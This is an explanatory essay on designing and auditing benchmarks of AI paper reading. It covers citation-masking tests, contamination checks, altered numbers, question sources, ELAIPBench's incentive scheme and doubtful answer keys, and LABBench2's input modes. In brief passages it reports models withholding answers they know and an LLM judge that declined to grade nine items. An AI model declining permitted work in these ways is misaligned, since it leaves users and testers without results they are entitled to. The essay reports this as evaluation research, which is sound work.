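Generating new questions automatically each year can keep a benchmark newer than the training data. *SCALAR* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) does this with citations in papers accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The software hides one citation in a paper and asks the model to choose the missing work from four in that paper's reference list. The original citation is the correct answer, so nobody needs to write an answer key. The software skips citations that list several works together, because more than one of them could fill the gap.

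Wang and colleagues set three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the sentence names the method or dataset that the hidden citation refers to, and the wrong options (distractors) are random works from the reference list. At the medium level, the sentence describes the work without naming it. At the hard level, the distractors also come from the same section of the paper, and the software removes the title, abstract, introduction and conclusion from every option. Each year's set has 600 questions, and in half of them the model has to match four hidden citations to four works.

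To check for contamination, Wang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o the text leading up to a hidden citation and checked whether the cited author's name appeared in the next 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) the model produced. Both models succeeded far more often on papers from earlier years than on papers from 2025. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the older papers were in the training data. However, Zhang and colleagues found this kind of before-and-after comparison unreliable, and the test used unaltered text, the style in which they saw performance fall. The difference could also arise because papers tend to cite recent work, so the 2025 papers cite more authors whose work was not in the training data.

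On the multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 25%, which is chance, GPT-4o averaged 72%, and GPT-5 with high reasoning averaged 96%. The best models from 2025 were therefore already close to the maximum score. Two doctoral students in computer science each answered 30 questions, ten at each level, and scored 93% and 87%. In the matching format, no model averaged above 43%, and GPT-5 scored 39%. This is odd, because GPT-5 identifies a single hidden citation 96% of the time, and when matching four it can also use elimination. The answer format may be part of the reason, but Wang and colleagues tested people only on the multiple-choice questions.

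A masked citation tests whether a model can connect a sentence with the content of another paper. Wang and colleagues examined 72 wrong answers and found that more than 70% were papers from the same field or with similar methods, so the harder questions require more than matching topics. But the model doesn't have to know what the citing paper found, whether its numbers support its claims or what its limitations are. It may not need most of the citing paper. In a trial of 50 easy questions with only titles and abstracts as options, GPT-4o-mini scored 86% whether it received all of it or just the section with the masked citation.

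A model may have useful memories even when the paper is new, because the paper may cite old, famous works. A model that has already learned about BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, can recognize the BERT paper among four options without learning anything from the 2025 article that cites it.

### Little-known papers

Testers can also choose papers that few people have written about. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of its 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors, and 17 were made up. Accuracy rose with a paper's citation count, starting at around 90 citations, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced the reference almost word for word. Titles and first authors were the easiest details to recall, while journals and page numbers needed many more citations.

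A model's recall of papers depends on its size as well as on how well known the papers are. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. Recall improved with the number of publications on the topic and with the size of the model, and in a subset of 16 models these two factors together explained 60% of the variation. A larger model may therefore recall a paper that is too obscure for a smaller one, so no fixed citation limit will keep excluding memorized papers as models grow. Both studies measured recall of bibliographic details, and a model may recall a paper's title without recalling its sample size.

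Benchmark builders have made opposite choices about highly cited papers. Chen and colleagues drew most of their papers from influential work, because readers want to explore it in depth. They sampled 3,521 accepted papers with at least 50 citations, along with 361 highly cited rejected papers and 361 rejected papers chosen at random. For *ELAIPBench*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) told their question writers to avoid highly cited or canonical papers so that models couldn't rely on memory.

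If scientists mostly ask models about well-known work, Chen and colleagues' rule matches how they use them. But it favours the papers that models are most likely to have memorized, so a high score is weaker evidence of how a model would handle a new manuscript. Dai and colleagues' rule lowers that risk, but an obscure paper may still be in the training data, or a model could guess its result from similar studies. A benchmark could include both kinds of paper and report the scores separately to show how much a paper's fame raises them.

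### Supplying the wrong paper

In another check, the tester keeps the question but swaps the paper for an unrelated one. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a simple version that pairs each question with a random passage from a different test item. A model that still answers correctly must have used memory, general knowledge or a guess. Unlike a closed-book run, this check keeps the input's length and layout the same, so any difference in scores comes only from the text's content.

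Other responses are harder to interpret. A model may notice that the paper doesn't fit and decline to answer, as a careful reader would, or it may take an answer from the wrong paper. Which it does depends heavily on the prompt. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models only a misleading source, and the rate at which they declined to answer rose from 12% to 78% when the prompt changed. A low score with the wrong paper therefore doesn't prove that a model remembers nothing, because the model may know the answer and withhold it.

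### Changing one number

The most direct check is to change a fact in the paper and see whether the answer changes too. In the invented pain trial, 42 of the 70 patients who completed the treatment had relief, or 60%. A tester could change the 42 to 49, making the figure 70%, and ask what percentage had relief. A model that answers 70% has used the supplied text, while one that answers 60% has probably used its memory. Any other answer is more likely a misreading or a guess.

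As with deleted passages, the tester has to change every copy of the number and everything calculated from it. Otherwise, a model that answers 60% may have read a copy that the tester missed. *Encode Once, Answer Many* describes a stricter design with two versions of a text, each with a different invented value in the same place. A model that relies on memory will give the same answer for both versions instead of the value in each.

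Changing a number in a paper can also test whether a model works out what follows from it. With the original figures, if none of the patients who left the trial had relief, the treatment did worse than the control, with relief rates of 42% and 45%. With the altered number, the same assumption leaves the treatment ahead, at 49% to 45%. A model that still argues that the missing patients could reverse the result in this way hasn't worked through the new figures.

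*PaperAnchor* (2026) describes a related test with a different purpose, which is to see whether a model repeats a wrong number when it reviews a paper. Its 60 arXiv papers are all newer than the training cutoffs of the three Claude models that review them. In one version of each paper, a number is wrong in one place and contradicts the rest of the text. The models can't know the true value from training, so they can catch the error only by comparing one part of the paper with another.

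Altered papers have to remain plausible. *ClashEval* (2024) includes more than 1,200 questions with source documents whose answers range from slightly to wildly wrong, so testers can compare how readily models accept small and large errors. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaces the treatment named in a clinical question and its evidence with an invented word, another medical treatment, a non-medical term or something toxic. A model that refuses to endorse a toxic substance despite a doctored trial may still have read the text, and counting its refusal as reliance on memory would penalize good judgement. A small change to a sample size or percentage avoids this problem.

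The method works best for facts that a tester can swap without making the paper inconsistent. The reason authors give for choosing an approach is much harder to alter, because the explanation usually runs through several sections and has to match the experiments. For questions about such reasons, combining new papers with a closed-book run is more practical.

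## Who writes the questions, and how they are filtered

A model could do well on one benchmark and badly on another built from the same papers, depending on who wrote the questions. For example, a reader who had seen only the abstract of the invented pain trial might ask how many patients took part, while a peer reviewer who had read the supplement might ask whether the missing patients could explain the result.

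### Readers who have seen only the abstract

QASPER consists of 5,049 questions on 1,585 papers about natural language processing. Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, recruited 25 graduate students and freelancers who regularly read such papers. These writers looked for papers that interested them, saw only the title and abstract, and wrote questions that the abstract didn't answer but the full text probably would. Another 51 people then read the papers and wrote the answers. Dasigi and colleagues paid both groups by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing.

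One question in QASPER is "What other political events are included in the database?" Like someone making a real request, the writer didn't know the answer and couldn't borrow the wording of the passage that contained it. Questions written this way are hard for simple search software. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), a standard keyword search ranked a correct passage first for only 22.7% of QASPER's questions.

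The drawback is that someone who has read only the abstract can't ask about an odd number in a table or a caveat in the appendix. Dasigi and colleagues checked 200 questions and found that a third could be asked of most papers in the field, such as "What datasets do they use?" The paper introducing PeerQA, a later benchmark, criticized QASPER for such generic questions, which it considered easy to answer from the full paper. The other two-thirds were specific to their papers, but answering a specific question may still only require finding a stated fact. For just over half of QASPER's questions, the answer is text copied from the paper.

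About one question in ten has no answer in the paper. For example, one writer asked what language a set of captions was in, which the paper doesn't state. These questions are useful because real readers ask them too, and the right response is to say that the paper gives no answer. Researchers who reuse QASPER to test search methods often remove them, since there is no passage to find. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* keeps 4,303 of the questions, and *Semantic Compression Trees* (2026) uses 173 answerable ones from 50 papers. Scores on these reduced sets don't measure whether a model reports that an answer is missing.

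QASPER's answers also contain mistakes. Dasigi and colleagues examined 100 questions that several people had answered and judged 75.8% of the individual answers correct. One printed example asks which five attributes of a dialogue the researchers analysed, but the key lists a sixth, "Model", which is probably a column heading that the annotator copied from a table. Dasigi and colleagues limit the effect of such mistakes by scoring each response against the available answer it matches best, since 98% of the questions they examined had at least one correct answer.

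### Peer reviewers

Reviewers read the whole manuscript and look for weaknesses, so they can ask about things an abstract doesn't mention. For *PeerQA*, Baumgärtner, Briscoe and Gurevych (2025) collected all 17,910 sentences ending in a question mark from the reviews of several conferences and journals. Many made sense only alongside the sentences before them, so a language model rewrote each question to stand alone and split double questions in two. The researchers then removed 30% of the resulting questions, including rhetorical questions, remarks about layout and faulty rewrites. They emailed the papers' authors, who dealt with 579 of the remaining questions, on 208 papers. Chen and colleagues also started from reviews, but used the replies that authors had already written.

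One of these questions concerns CGExpan and LM-base, two methods for extending a list of related names. The reviewer found the difference in their results striking and asked for more insight into it. The authors replied that CGExpan does much better on curated data but worse on text written by ordinary users, because of an assumption in the method. A reader would have to study the results to think of this question, and would need an explanation as well as a number to answer it.

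Reviewers' questions are also biased. In a sample of 100, 44% asked the authors to clarify their methods or data, and 12% asked them to justify a decision. Every paper had been accepted, so questions that exposed a fatal flaw are unlikely to appear. About 90% of the questions concern machine learning or language processing, fields where reviews are often public. The authors who replied were volunteers, and they answered fewer than 5% of the available questions.

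Authors are the best people to explain what they did, but Baumgärtner and colleagues found that some authors' answers included information that a reader could not get from the paper. Authors marked 112 of the 579 questions as unanswerable, in some cases because they had answered the reviewer in their reply but never added the explanation to the paper.

### Paid experts and language models

Benchmark builders can also pay experts to write questions. *AirQA*, for example, is a human-annotated set of 1,246 questions about artificial intelligence papers. Experts can write questions that test a particular skill, such as combining two tables, without waiting for a reader to ask such a question. But they write for a test rather than for their own work, and the terms of their pay can affect what they write.

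Generating questions with a language model is far cheaper than having experts write them. For *CS-54k* (2025), an automated process turned 14,474 artificial intelligence papers into about 54,000 question-answer pairs on topics such as motivation, methods and experimental results. By contrast, the 403 expert-written questions in *ELAIPBench* took six months and cost about 50,000 yuan, or $7,000.

Dai and colleagues, who built *ELAIPBench*, argue that a model's own understanding limits the questions it can write. A model that misses the significance of the patients who left the pain trial won't write questions about them. Models also write some faulty questions, but they can always write more, so testers can discard many good questions along with the bad. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), a benchmark on UK public health guidance, used a language model as a strict filter, meant to catch nearly all the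 faulty questions even if it rejected many valid ones. The risk is that some of the rejected questions are sound but difficult. Imran and Solanky, whose benchmark produced nearly perfect scores, also had a model write their questions.

### Keeping only the questions that models get wrong

Most questions may be easy for current models, whoever writes them. Many benchmark builders therefore use adversarial filtering, which means testing the questions on chosen models and keeping only those the models get wrong. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark based on exam questions with images, began with 68,214 questions. The researchers removed duplicates and broken images, then ran the rest through four models in turn, dropping the questions each one answered correctly. This left 3,466 questions, about 5% of the original set.

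Filtering out questions that a model already answers correctly leaves more room to measure progress, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key. A model that answers 80% of the sound questions correctly will leave 190 of them in the set. It will seldom match a wrong key, so perhaps 45 of the 50 faulty questions will also remain. Faulty questions would then make up 19% of the set, up from 5%. If a second model of the same ability made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 38 sound questions and 40 faulty ones. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the faulty share would rise more slowly.

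Benchmark makers usually guard against wrong answer keys by checking them separately. For *KMMMU*, the researchers took answers from official sources and had people verify the questions before any model saw them. Many errors got into Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. Its organizers rejected any question that a leading AI model could answer at the time, according to the University of Sydney (2026). A later audit, *HLE-Verified* (2026), confirmed 668 items as correct and left another 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the audited version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose original wording or key was wrong, so some of the models' apparent failures were due to errors in the exam.

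A score on a filtered benchmark is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the builders have removed the questions that models handle well. A model that scores 10% on such a benchmark may answer 90% of a scientist's questions correctly. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), researchers looking for failures on simple questions chose not to search for inputs designed to defeat models, reasoning that such inputs seldom resemble the awkward cases that arise in real work.

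### How ELAIPBench rewards difficulty

*ELAIPBench*, released in October 2025, uses paid experts and adversarial filtering. It has 403 multiple-choice questions on 137 artificial intelligence papers. Dai and colleagues recruited 20 annotators who had all published in the field and gave them three separate roles.

Ten people wrote the questions, using papers they knew thoroughly. Each question has four options, an answer key and the passages that support the key. Of the 403 questions, 88 have one correct option and 315 have two or three. Writers were told to make the wrong options tempting, with misleading phrasing or partly true statements.

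GPT-4o-mini, Qwen 2.5 14B and GLM-4-Flash then tried to answer each question with access to the paper. If any of them chose the right answer, the writer had to revise the question, which happened to 67% of first drafts. A writer can make the models fail by requiring more careful reading or by making the question ambiguous, and the question passes the filter either way.

Next, one of four evidence checkers tried to answer the question from the writer's selected passages. If the checker's answer matched the answer key, both the writer and the checker earned a bonus of 30 yuan, about $4. Otherwise, the writer had to improve the passages or the question and send it through the filter and the check again. On the first try, 38% of the questions failed this check.

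Finally, one of six answer checkers tried the question with the whole paper but without the selected passages. The result determined both the difficulty label and the bonuses:

| Answer checker's result | Label | Writer's bonus | Answer checker's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct within 20 minutes | Easy | None | 30 yuan |
| Correct after more than 20 minutes | Moderate | 30 yuan | None |
| Wrong | Hard | 60 yuan | None |

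Writers therefore earned the most, 60 yuan, when another expert disagreed with their answer key. A difficult question with a sound key would earn this amount, but so would a question with a doubtful key if it had passed the evidence check.

A response gets full credit if it selects every correct option and no wrong ones, and no credit otherwise. When the correct options are A, B and D, a model that chooses only B and D scores zero, the same as one that chooses only C.

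### What the headline scores measure

Dai and colleagues report that human experts scored 48.14%, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 39.95%. The human score comes from the answer checkers, whose results also define the difficulty labels. A question is labeled "hard" only if the checker got it wrong, so the checkers scored 100% on the 194 easy and moderate questions and 0% on the 209 hard ones. The human score is therefore 194 divided by 403.

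Dai and colleagues describe this as accuracy within 20 minutes, but the checkers took longer than that on all 109 moderate questions. They answered only 85 questions, or 21%, correctly within the limit. A sound comparison with people would require new readers to answer the finished questions.

The reported percentages convert into these numbers of correct answers:

| Questions | Number | Answer checkers | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | Expected from guessing |
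|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and moderate | 194 | 194 (100%) | 159 (82%) | 154 (79%) | about 27 (14%) |
| Hard | 209 | 0 (0%) | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) | about 27 (13%) |
| All | 403 | 194 (48%) | 161 (40%) | 156 (39%) | about 54 (13%) |

The rates in the guessing column depend on the number of possible answers. When one of four options is correct, a guess succeeds 25% of the time. When two or three are correct, there are six possible pairs and four possible triples, so a guess succeeds 10% of the time. The answer checkers' scores imply that 38 of the hard questions have one correct option and 171 have several, so the average success rate for guessing is about 13%.

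The published results contain some mistakes. For GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning, the overall score is higher than its score on either type of question, which is impossible. The scores on language-processing papers fit 205 questions, not the 220 that Dai and colleagues list. Although they describe the results as averages of three runs, every model's overall score corresponds to a whole number of questions, which would be surprising for true averages. These problems don't affect the split in the table above, where the counts add up.

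DeepSeek-V3 answered 82% of the easy and moderate questions correctly but only 1% of the hard ones, so its overall score of 39.95% does not indicate moderate ability across the whole set. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, answered 74% of the easy and moderate questions correctly and none of the hard ones. No model got more than two hard questions right in any of the 21 set-ups that Dai and colleagues tested.

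### Tempting options or contested keys

A model that picked answers at random would get about 27 of the hard questions right. The models scored far below that, so something must be drawing them away from the answers marked correct.

All-or-nothing scoring counts near misses as complete failures, and may account for many of the failures on questions with several correct options. But it can't account for the failures on the 38 hard questions with one correct option. Guessing would get nine or ten of those right, and no model can have got more than two.

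Haste by the answer checkers doesn't explain the result either. They could earn a bonus by finishing within 20 minutes, so some may have carelessly missed questions they could have solved. But if most hard questions were ordinary ones that a hurried checker got wrong, the models should have answered many of them correctly, as they did with the moderate ones.

That leaves two main explanations. One is that the wrong options are very tempting. Dai and colleagues asked for tempting wrong options in their instructions, and the three-model filter kept the questions whose options had fooled language models. The questions that also fooled an expert would be the most tempting, so a score below chance is possible even if every key is right. The other explanation is that many keys are wrong or open to dispute. A careful reader or model that chose the better-supported answer would then be marked wrong.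 These questions would be labelled "hard", because a question gets that label whenever the answer checker disagrees with the key.

Dai and colleagues print some questions whose answer keys a reader could contest. One, based on a paper about a method called Astute RAG, asks which approach "most effectively" reduces the harm from bad search results. The answer key lists both B and D. In option B, the model combines its own knowledge with the retrieved text and resolves conflicts between them. In option D, the model answers from its own knowledge and uses the retrieved text only as a check, without integrating conflicting information. It is hard to see how both can be the most effective.

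In another question, the model must identify a method's hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose rather than let the system learn. The answer key includes a threshold that the researchers fixed at 10%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, first accepted the threshold and then rejected it because the researchers hadn't tuned it. The usual definition of a hyperparameter supports the key, but the question asks for an answer "based on the experimental section", which gives the model's reading some support. Dai and colleagues present this response as an example of a model abandoning a correct answer as it keeps reasoning.

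Every question passed the evidence check, which is the best reply to these doubts. A second annotator reached the key from the selected passages, which would happen by luck only 10% to 25% of the time, so slips such as typing the wrong letter are unlikely to be common. However, the writer chose the passages to support the key, so the checker might not see a caveat elsewhere in the paper that pointed to another option. The checker also earned a bonus only by matching the key, and a checker who saw a question again after a revision would already know which answer had failed. The check is therefore good evidence that the passages point to the key, but weaker evidence that no other answer is defensible.

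Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys by analysing the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Their method flags a question when stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to choose the key. GPT-5.4, acting as referee, judged that 95% of the 200 most strongly flagged questions had wrong keys. They also treat unanimous disagreement with a key as a warning sign. But they point out that a plausible wrong option can attract strong models in the same way, so a flagged question needs human review before anyone changes its key.

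Their data includes GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that follows the opposite rule. It keeps a question only if two independent experts both choose the key. Land and Bikel's method flagged 6 of its 165 questions, or 4%. The rule makes the keys more trustworthy, but it also removes every sound question that either expert gets wrong. *ELAIPBench* keeps such questions and pays extra for them, so it needs another way to show that their keys are right.

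Each explanation probably applies to some questions, but Dai and colleagues' results don't show how many. Contested answer keys probably contributed a lot to the low scores. If tempting options were the only cause, ten writers would have had to mislead every model on at least 207 of 209 questions, even though the same models answered roughly 80% of the writers' other questions correctly.

### What independent regrading would settle

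Independent experts could check the answer key by answering the questions without seeing it. At least two should answer each question, working separately, with the whole paper, no time limit and no bonus that depends on the result. The hard questions should be mixed with others and left unlabeled, so that the experts don't expect a trick. Where their answers differ from the key, they should compare the question writer's passages with the evidence for the other answer and decide which answer the paper supports. Without this second step, they could be misled by the same tempting option as the original checker.

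If the regraders upheld nearly all the keys, the 1% score would be strong evidence that models misread papers in ways that a careful expert does not. If they rejected half of the hard keys and the testers dropped those questions, DeepSeek-V3's score would rise from 40% to about 54%, or to 82% if they rejected all of the hard keys. The same responses could therefore suggest that models read papers poorly or fairly well.

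The public *ELAIPBench Dataset* contains the questions, answer keys, supporting passages and full text of the papers. Its description doesn't list a difficulty label, so regraders would need to get the labels from Dai and colleagues or check all 403 questions.

Testing stronger models would also help show whether the answer keys are correct. If these models began to choose the keyed answers on the hard questions, the keys would look correct and the questions merely difficult. If they kept rejecting those answers while approaching 100% on the other questions, the keys would look more doubtful. It would also help to know which answers the models chose instead. If they agreed on one, regraders would know what to examine, whereas scattered answers would suggest that the questions are vague.

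### Step-by-step reasoning

Dai and colleagues also found that models often did worse when they reasoned before answering. They tested seven models, first asking for only the answer and then asking them to think step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | All questions, answer only | All questions, step by step | Moderate questions, answer only | Moderate questions, step by step |
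|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7 | 25.8 | 79.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.5 | 36.0 | 77.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.2 | 31.8 | 73.4 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7 | 32.8 | 75.2 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.0 | 29.8 | 78.9 | 42.2 |
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 25.3 | 75.2 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 | 38.7 | 35.2 | 74.3 | 62.4 |

Only Qwen3-8B improved when it reasoned, by two questions. Scores on the easy questions hardly changed, and the models already got almost none of the hard questions right without reasoning, so nearly all of the decline was on the moderate ones. DeepSeek-V3, for example, answered 41 fewer questions correctly when it reasoned, and 40 of those were moderate.

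Models trained to reason at length did no better overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 25.8%, well below DeepSeek-V3. The thinking version of GPT-5 scored 37.2%. It got six fewer questions right than the ordinary version, a difference too small to mean much. It did better on questions with one correct option (46.6% against 31.8%) and worse on those with several (34.6% against 40.6%).

To find out why, Dai and colleagues read a sample of 30 wrong answers. In more than half, the model had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it while checking. This fits the drop in scores, but a sample of wrong answers can't show how often checking turned a wrong answer into a right one. The count also depends on the answer key being correct, which is doubtful for cases like the hyperparameter question.

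The limit on response length may have contributed. Models giving only an answer could write up to 32 tokens, and models that reasoned could write up to 4,096. A reasoning model that reached the limit before choosing an option would score zero. QwQ-32B, which wrote the longest responses, had the lowest score, 9.7%. But the limit doesn't easily explain why the losses from step-by-step prompting fell on the moderate questions, since responses to easy and moderate questions were about the same length.

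These results cover only models released up to August 2025. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with later models or a higher limit, so it isn't known whether reasoning still lowers scores on this test. A rerun should report how many responses were cut off and give separate results for the 194 questions that the answer checkers got right, whose answer keys are less doubtful.

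## Supplying the paper: text, page images, figures or a search

A question can test different skills depending on how the paper is supplied to the model. Suppose the researchers in the invented pain trial had reported their relief rates only as bars in a chart. A model given the extracted text would not see the bars. A model given a picture of the chart would only have to judge the height of the right bar. A model given the whole article would first have to find the chart, and one given only the question and a web search tool would also have to find the article. Scores could differ widely across these conditions, even though the correct answer would always be 60%.

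### Extracted text

A PDF file records where each character sits on the page, but often not which column, sentence or table cell it belongs to, so extraction software has to reconstruct the reading order. The software can run two columns together, separate a table's headings from its numbers or turn an equation into a meaningless string. When extraction works, the model gets every word and number exactly as printed.

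Chen and colleagues used MinerU to convert each PDF into Markdown, a plain-text format that can represent headings and tables. They cut papers that were too long for the model, so the appendices were the part most likely to be lost.

Text extraction usually keeps a figure's caption but loses the picture. A model can still answer a question about the figure if the paper describes the result in words, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model can read charts. In the excerpts Chen and colleagues print for their AnimateDiff question, GPT-5 said, when given the text, that skipping the first training stage entangles appearance and motion. When given images of the pages, it reported the watermarks visible in the appendix figure.

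### Page images

A harness can instead turn each page into a picture, which preserves the charts, equations and layout. The model then converts the picture into a limited number of tokens, which can make small print illegible. Chen and colleagues rendered pages at 200 dots per inch, which makes a US letter page 2,200 pixels high. Some models take in smaller images than that. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the company's testers shrank the longer side of screenshots to at most 1,568 pixels for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and 2,576 for Mythos 5. At the smaller limit, a page rendered at 200 dots per inch would shrink by more than a quarter in height.

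The table gives Chen and colleagues' scores for correctness and completeness combined, out of 100, on their free-text questions.

| Model | Extracted text | Page images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.20 | 57.07 | −11.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.79 | 46.95 | −13.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.48 | 53.74 | −4.74 |
| Qwen3 | 56.26 | 20.16 | −36.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.40 | 54.72 | −10.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.64 | 54.89 | −9.75 |
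| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.46 | 54.32 | −7.14 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models understand research papers better from text than from images, because they lose information when they compress the images. But part of the gap comes from the design of the test. The image runs included only the first 15 pages of each paper, while the text runs included as much as the model could accept, and machine-learning papers often run well past 15 pages with references and appendices. The questions also favor text, because the annotators kept only those whose answers the final paper states in words. The Qwen3 row, which shows by far the largest drop, probably compares two different models, since the version named for the text run, Qwen3-235B-A22B, doesn't accept images.

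Individual failures are hard to diagnose for the same reason. One question is about the settings that the developers of SQL-PaLM, a text-to-SQL system, chose when they adapted a model for the task. From the text, GPT-5 correctly gave a rank of 32, a learning rate of 0.0001 and the small Gecko version of PaLM 2. From the page images, it gave a rank of 64, a learning rate of 0.0005 and the large version of PaLM 2, all wrong. It may have misread the page, or the page may have fallen outside the first 15 and GPT-5 may have made up plausible values.

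In another example, when given page images, GPT-5 said a paper did not study a "weight threshold", but when given the text, it found the experiment and quoted its results. The images covered only the first 15 pages, so if the experiment came later, GPT-5 answered correctly for the pages it had. Running it on the extracted text of the same 15 pages would have shown whether the problem was poor reading of the images or missing pages.

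Newer models also seem to do worse with images than with extracted text, though the evidence comes from government documents. OfficeQA Pro, a test by the software company Databricks, has 133 hard questions about old US Treasury bulletins. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66.2% with extracted text in Anthropic's own harness and 48.1% with images of the documents in Databricks' harness. Other differences between the harnesses may account for some of the 18-point gap.

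### Retrieved passages

A retrieval system usually chooses passages from a paper by scoring each one for similarity to the question. Sending only the best few costs less than sending the whole paper and makes long papers manageable. Retrieval works best when the question and the passage share vocabulary. A question about whether the invented trial's treatment relieves more patients would probably bring back the abstract and the results table, which both mention relief. The supplement's sentence about patients leaving early may never mention relief, so the search could easily miss it, and the model would then have no way to notice the problem, however well it reasons.

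*SciDQA* allows a fair comparison because it tested GPT-4o with both the full text and retrieved passages. The model scored about seven points lower with retrieved passages.

Chen and colleagues tested five retrieval systems, two of which search page images instead of text. Their scores for correctness and completeness ranged from 16.77 for VDocRAG to 30.28 for HippoRAG2, less than half of GPT-5's 68.20 with the full text. However, the retrieval systems used small models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Two ordinary models of about that size, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, scored only 32.72 and 35.27 on the same benchmark. Most of the gap with GPT-5 is therefore probably due to model size, and retrieval may account for only a few points of HippoRAG2's gap. The comparison is weak evidence of how GPT-5 would do with retrieved passages.

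Chen and colleagues also examined individual failures. In one, MemoRAG, one of the five systems, was asked when a certain gap between a model's performance on training data and on test data can be negative. The search returned a passage with the answer, that this can happen when the test data is simpler than the training data. But MemoRAG replied that it depends on whether a player has enough "SCs and units" to avoid disbandment, which sounds like the rules of a strategy game.

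They classify a second MemoRAG failure as a failed search, but the retrieved passages they print don't quite support that. The question was what made a new method for training search systems better than earlier work, and the passages mention two of the three factors in the answer key. MemoRAG's answer instead described a method for job-shop scheduling, an unrelated planning problem. Since the model had useful evidence and didn't use it, a better search alone might not have fixed the answer.

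To find out where a retrieval system fails, a tester can supply the correct passages by hand. If the answers improve, the search was missing evidence. If they don't, the model can't use the evidence it gets.

### LABBench2: one figure, three settings

The clearest measurements of how the input affects performance come from biology. LAB-Bench, released in 2024, was a set of multiple-choice tests of practical research skills. Its figure questions, FigQA, supplied the relevant figure as an image, so the model never had to find it. By 2026 the best models scored close to full marks on parts of the benchmark.

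*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with 1,912 harder tasks. Most of the team works at Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI systems for scientists. For the figure and table questions, the team paid experts who had, or were working towards, a doctorate in biology or a related field. The questions have no answer options, so the model has to produce the answer itself.

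The writers had to make sure that a figure question could not be answered from anything else in the paper, including the main text, and that no other source contradicted the answer. Reviewers then checked both points over several rounds. The first requirement rules out questions that a model could answer from a nearby sentence that repeats the number, a flaw that makes many figure questions unreliable.

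Each of the 101 figure questions and 100 table questions comes in three modes. In the image mode, the model receives a picture of the right figure or table. In the PDF mode, it receives the whole paper and must find the figure or table itself. In the third mode, it receives only the question and must find the paper too. Laurent and colleagues call this mode retrieval, but "open search" is a clearer name because the model searches outside sources, not one supplied document. Two other sets use open search: LitQA3, with 168 questions on the full text of papers, and SuppQA2, with 125 questions on supplementary files.

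The leaderboard on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* page covers five models from late 2025 and early 2026. The table gives the best score in each mode.

| Evidence | What the model receives | Best score | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | Image of the figure | 0.663 | GPT-5.2 |
| Figures | Whole PDF | 0.644 | GPT-5.2 |
| Figures | Question only | 0.426 | GPT-5.2 |
| Tables | Image of the table | 0.950 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
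| Tables | Whole PDF | 0.880 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Tables | Question only | 0.700 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Main text | Question only | 0.851 | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Supplements | Question only | 0.368 | GPT-5.2 Pro |

For figures, the scores correspond to 67 correct answers out of 101 when GPT-5.2 was given the figure, 65 when it was given the paper and 43 when it had to find the paper itself. It got 34 questions wrong even with the figure in front of it. Having to find the figure within the paper added only two errors, while having to find the paper as well added another 22. If it read the papers it found as well as the ones it was given, it must have reached the right figure about two times in three.

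Tables are a different case. The best model read them almost perfectly, so most of the loss came from finding them.

Three different models lead the table rows, so the drop in the top score from 0.950 to 0.700 doesn't describe any one model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.950 with the image and must have fallen by at least 25 points in open search, where no model beat 0.700. GPT-5.2 Pro scored that 0.700, so it can't have fallen by more than 25 points. A scientist who chooses a model from the image scores alone might pick one that is worse at finding tables.

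Laurent and colleagues found that web search helped most on questions about the text of papers, patents and trial records. Models still did far worse on questions about supplements. The researchers suspect this is because supplements come in so many formats, including spreadsheets, data files and further PDFs. A model may find the right article but be unable to open the file that holds the answer.

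### Reruns, tools and harnesses

Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* (2026), an entry in a collection of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, reports June 2026 reruns of GPT-5.2. The model scored 0.799 on LitQA3 with tools, against 0.815 in the original results. It scored 0.525 on the figure images without tools, against 0.564, a difference of four questions. Both gaps are smaller than the rerun's standard error, so the reruns broadly confirm the published scores.

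The LitQA3 rerun covers 159 of the 168 questions, because the LLM judge declined to grade the other nine and Inspect Evals left them out. Counting all nine as wrong would lower the score to 0.756, a larger change than the difference between the two runs.

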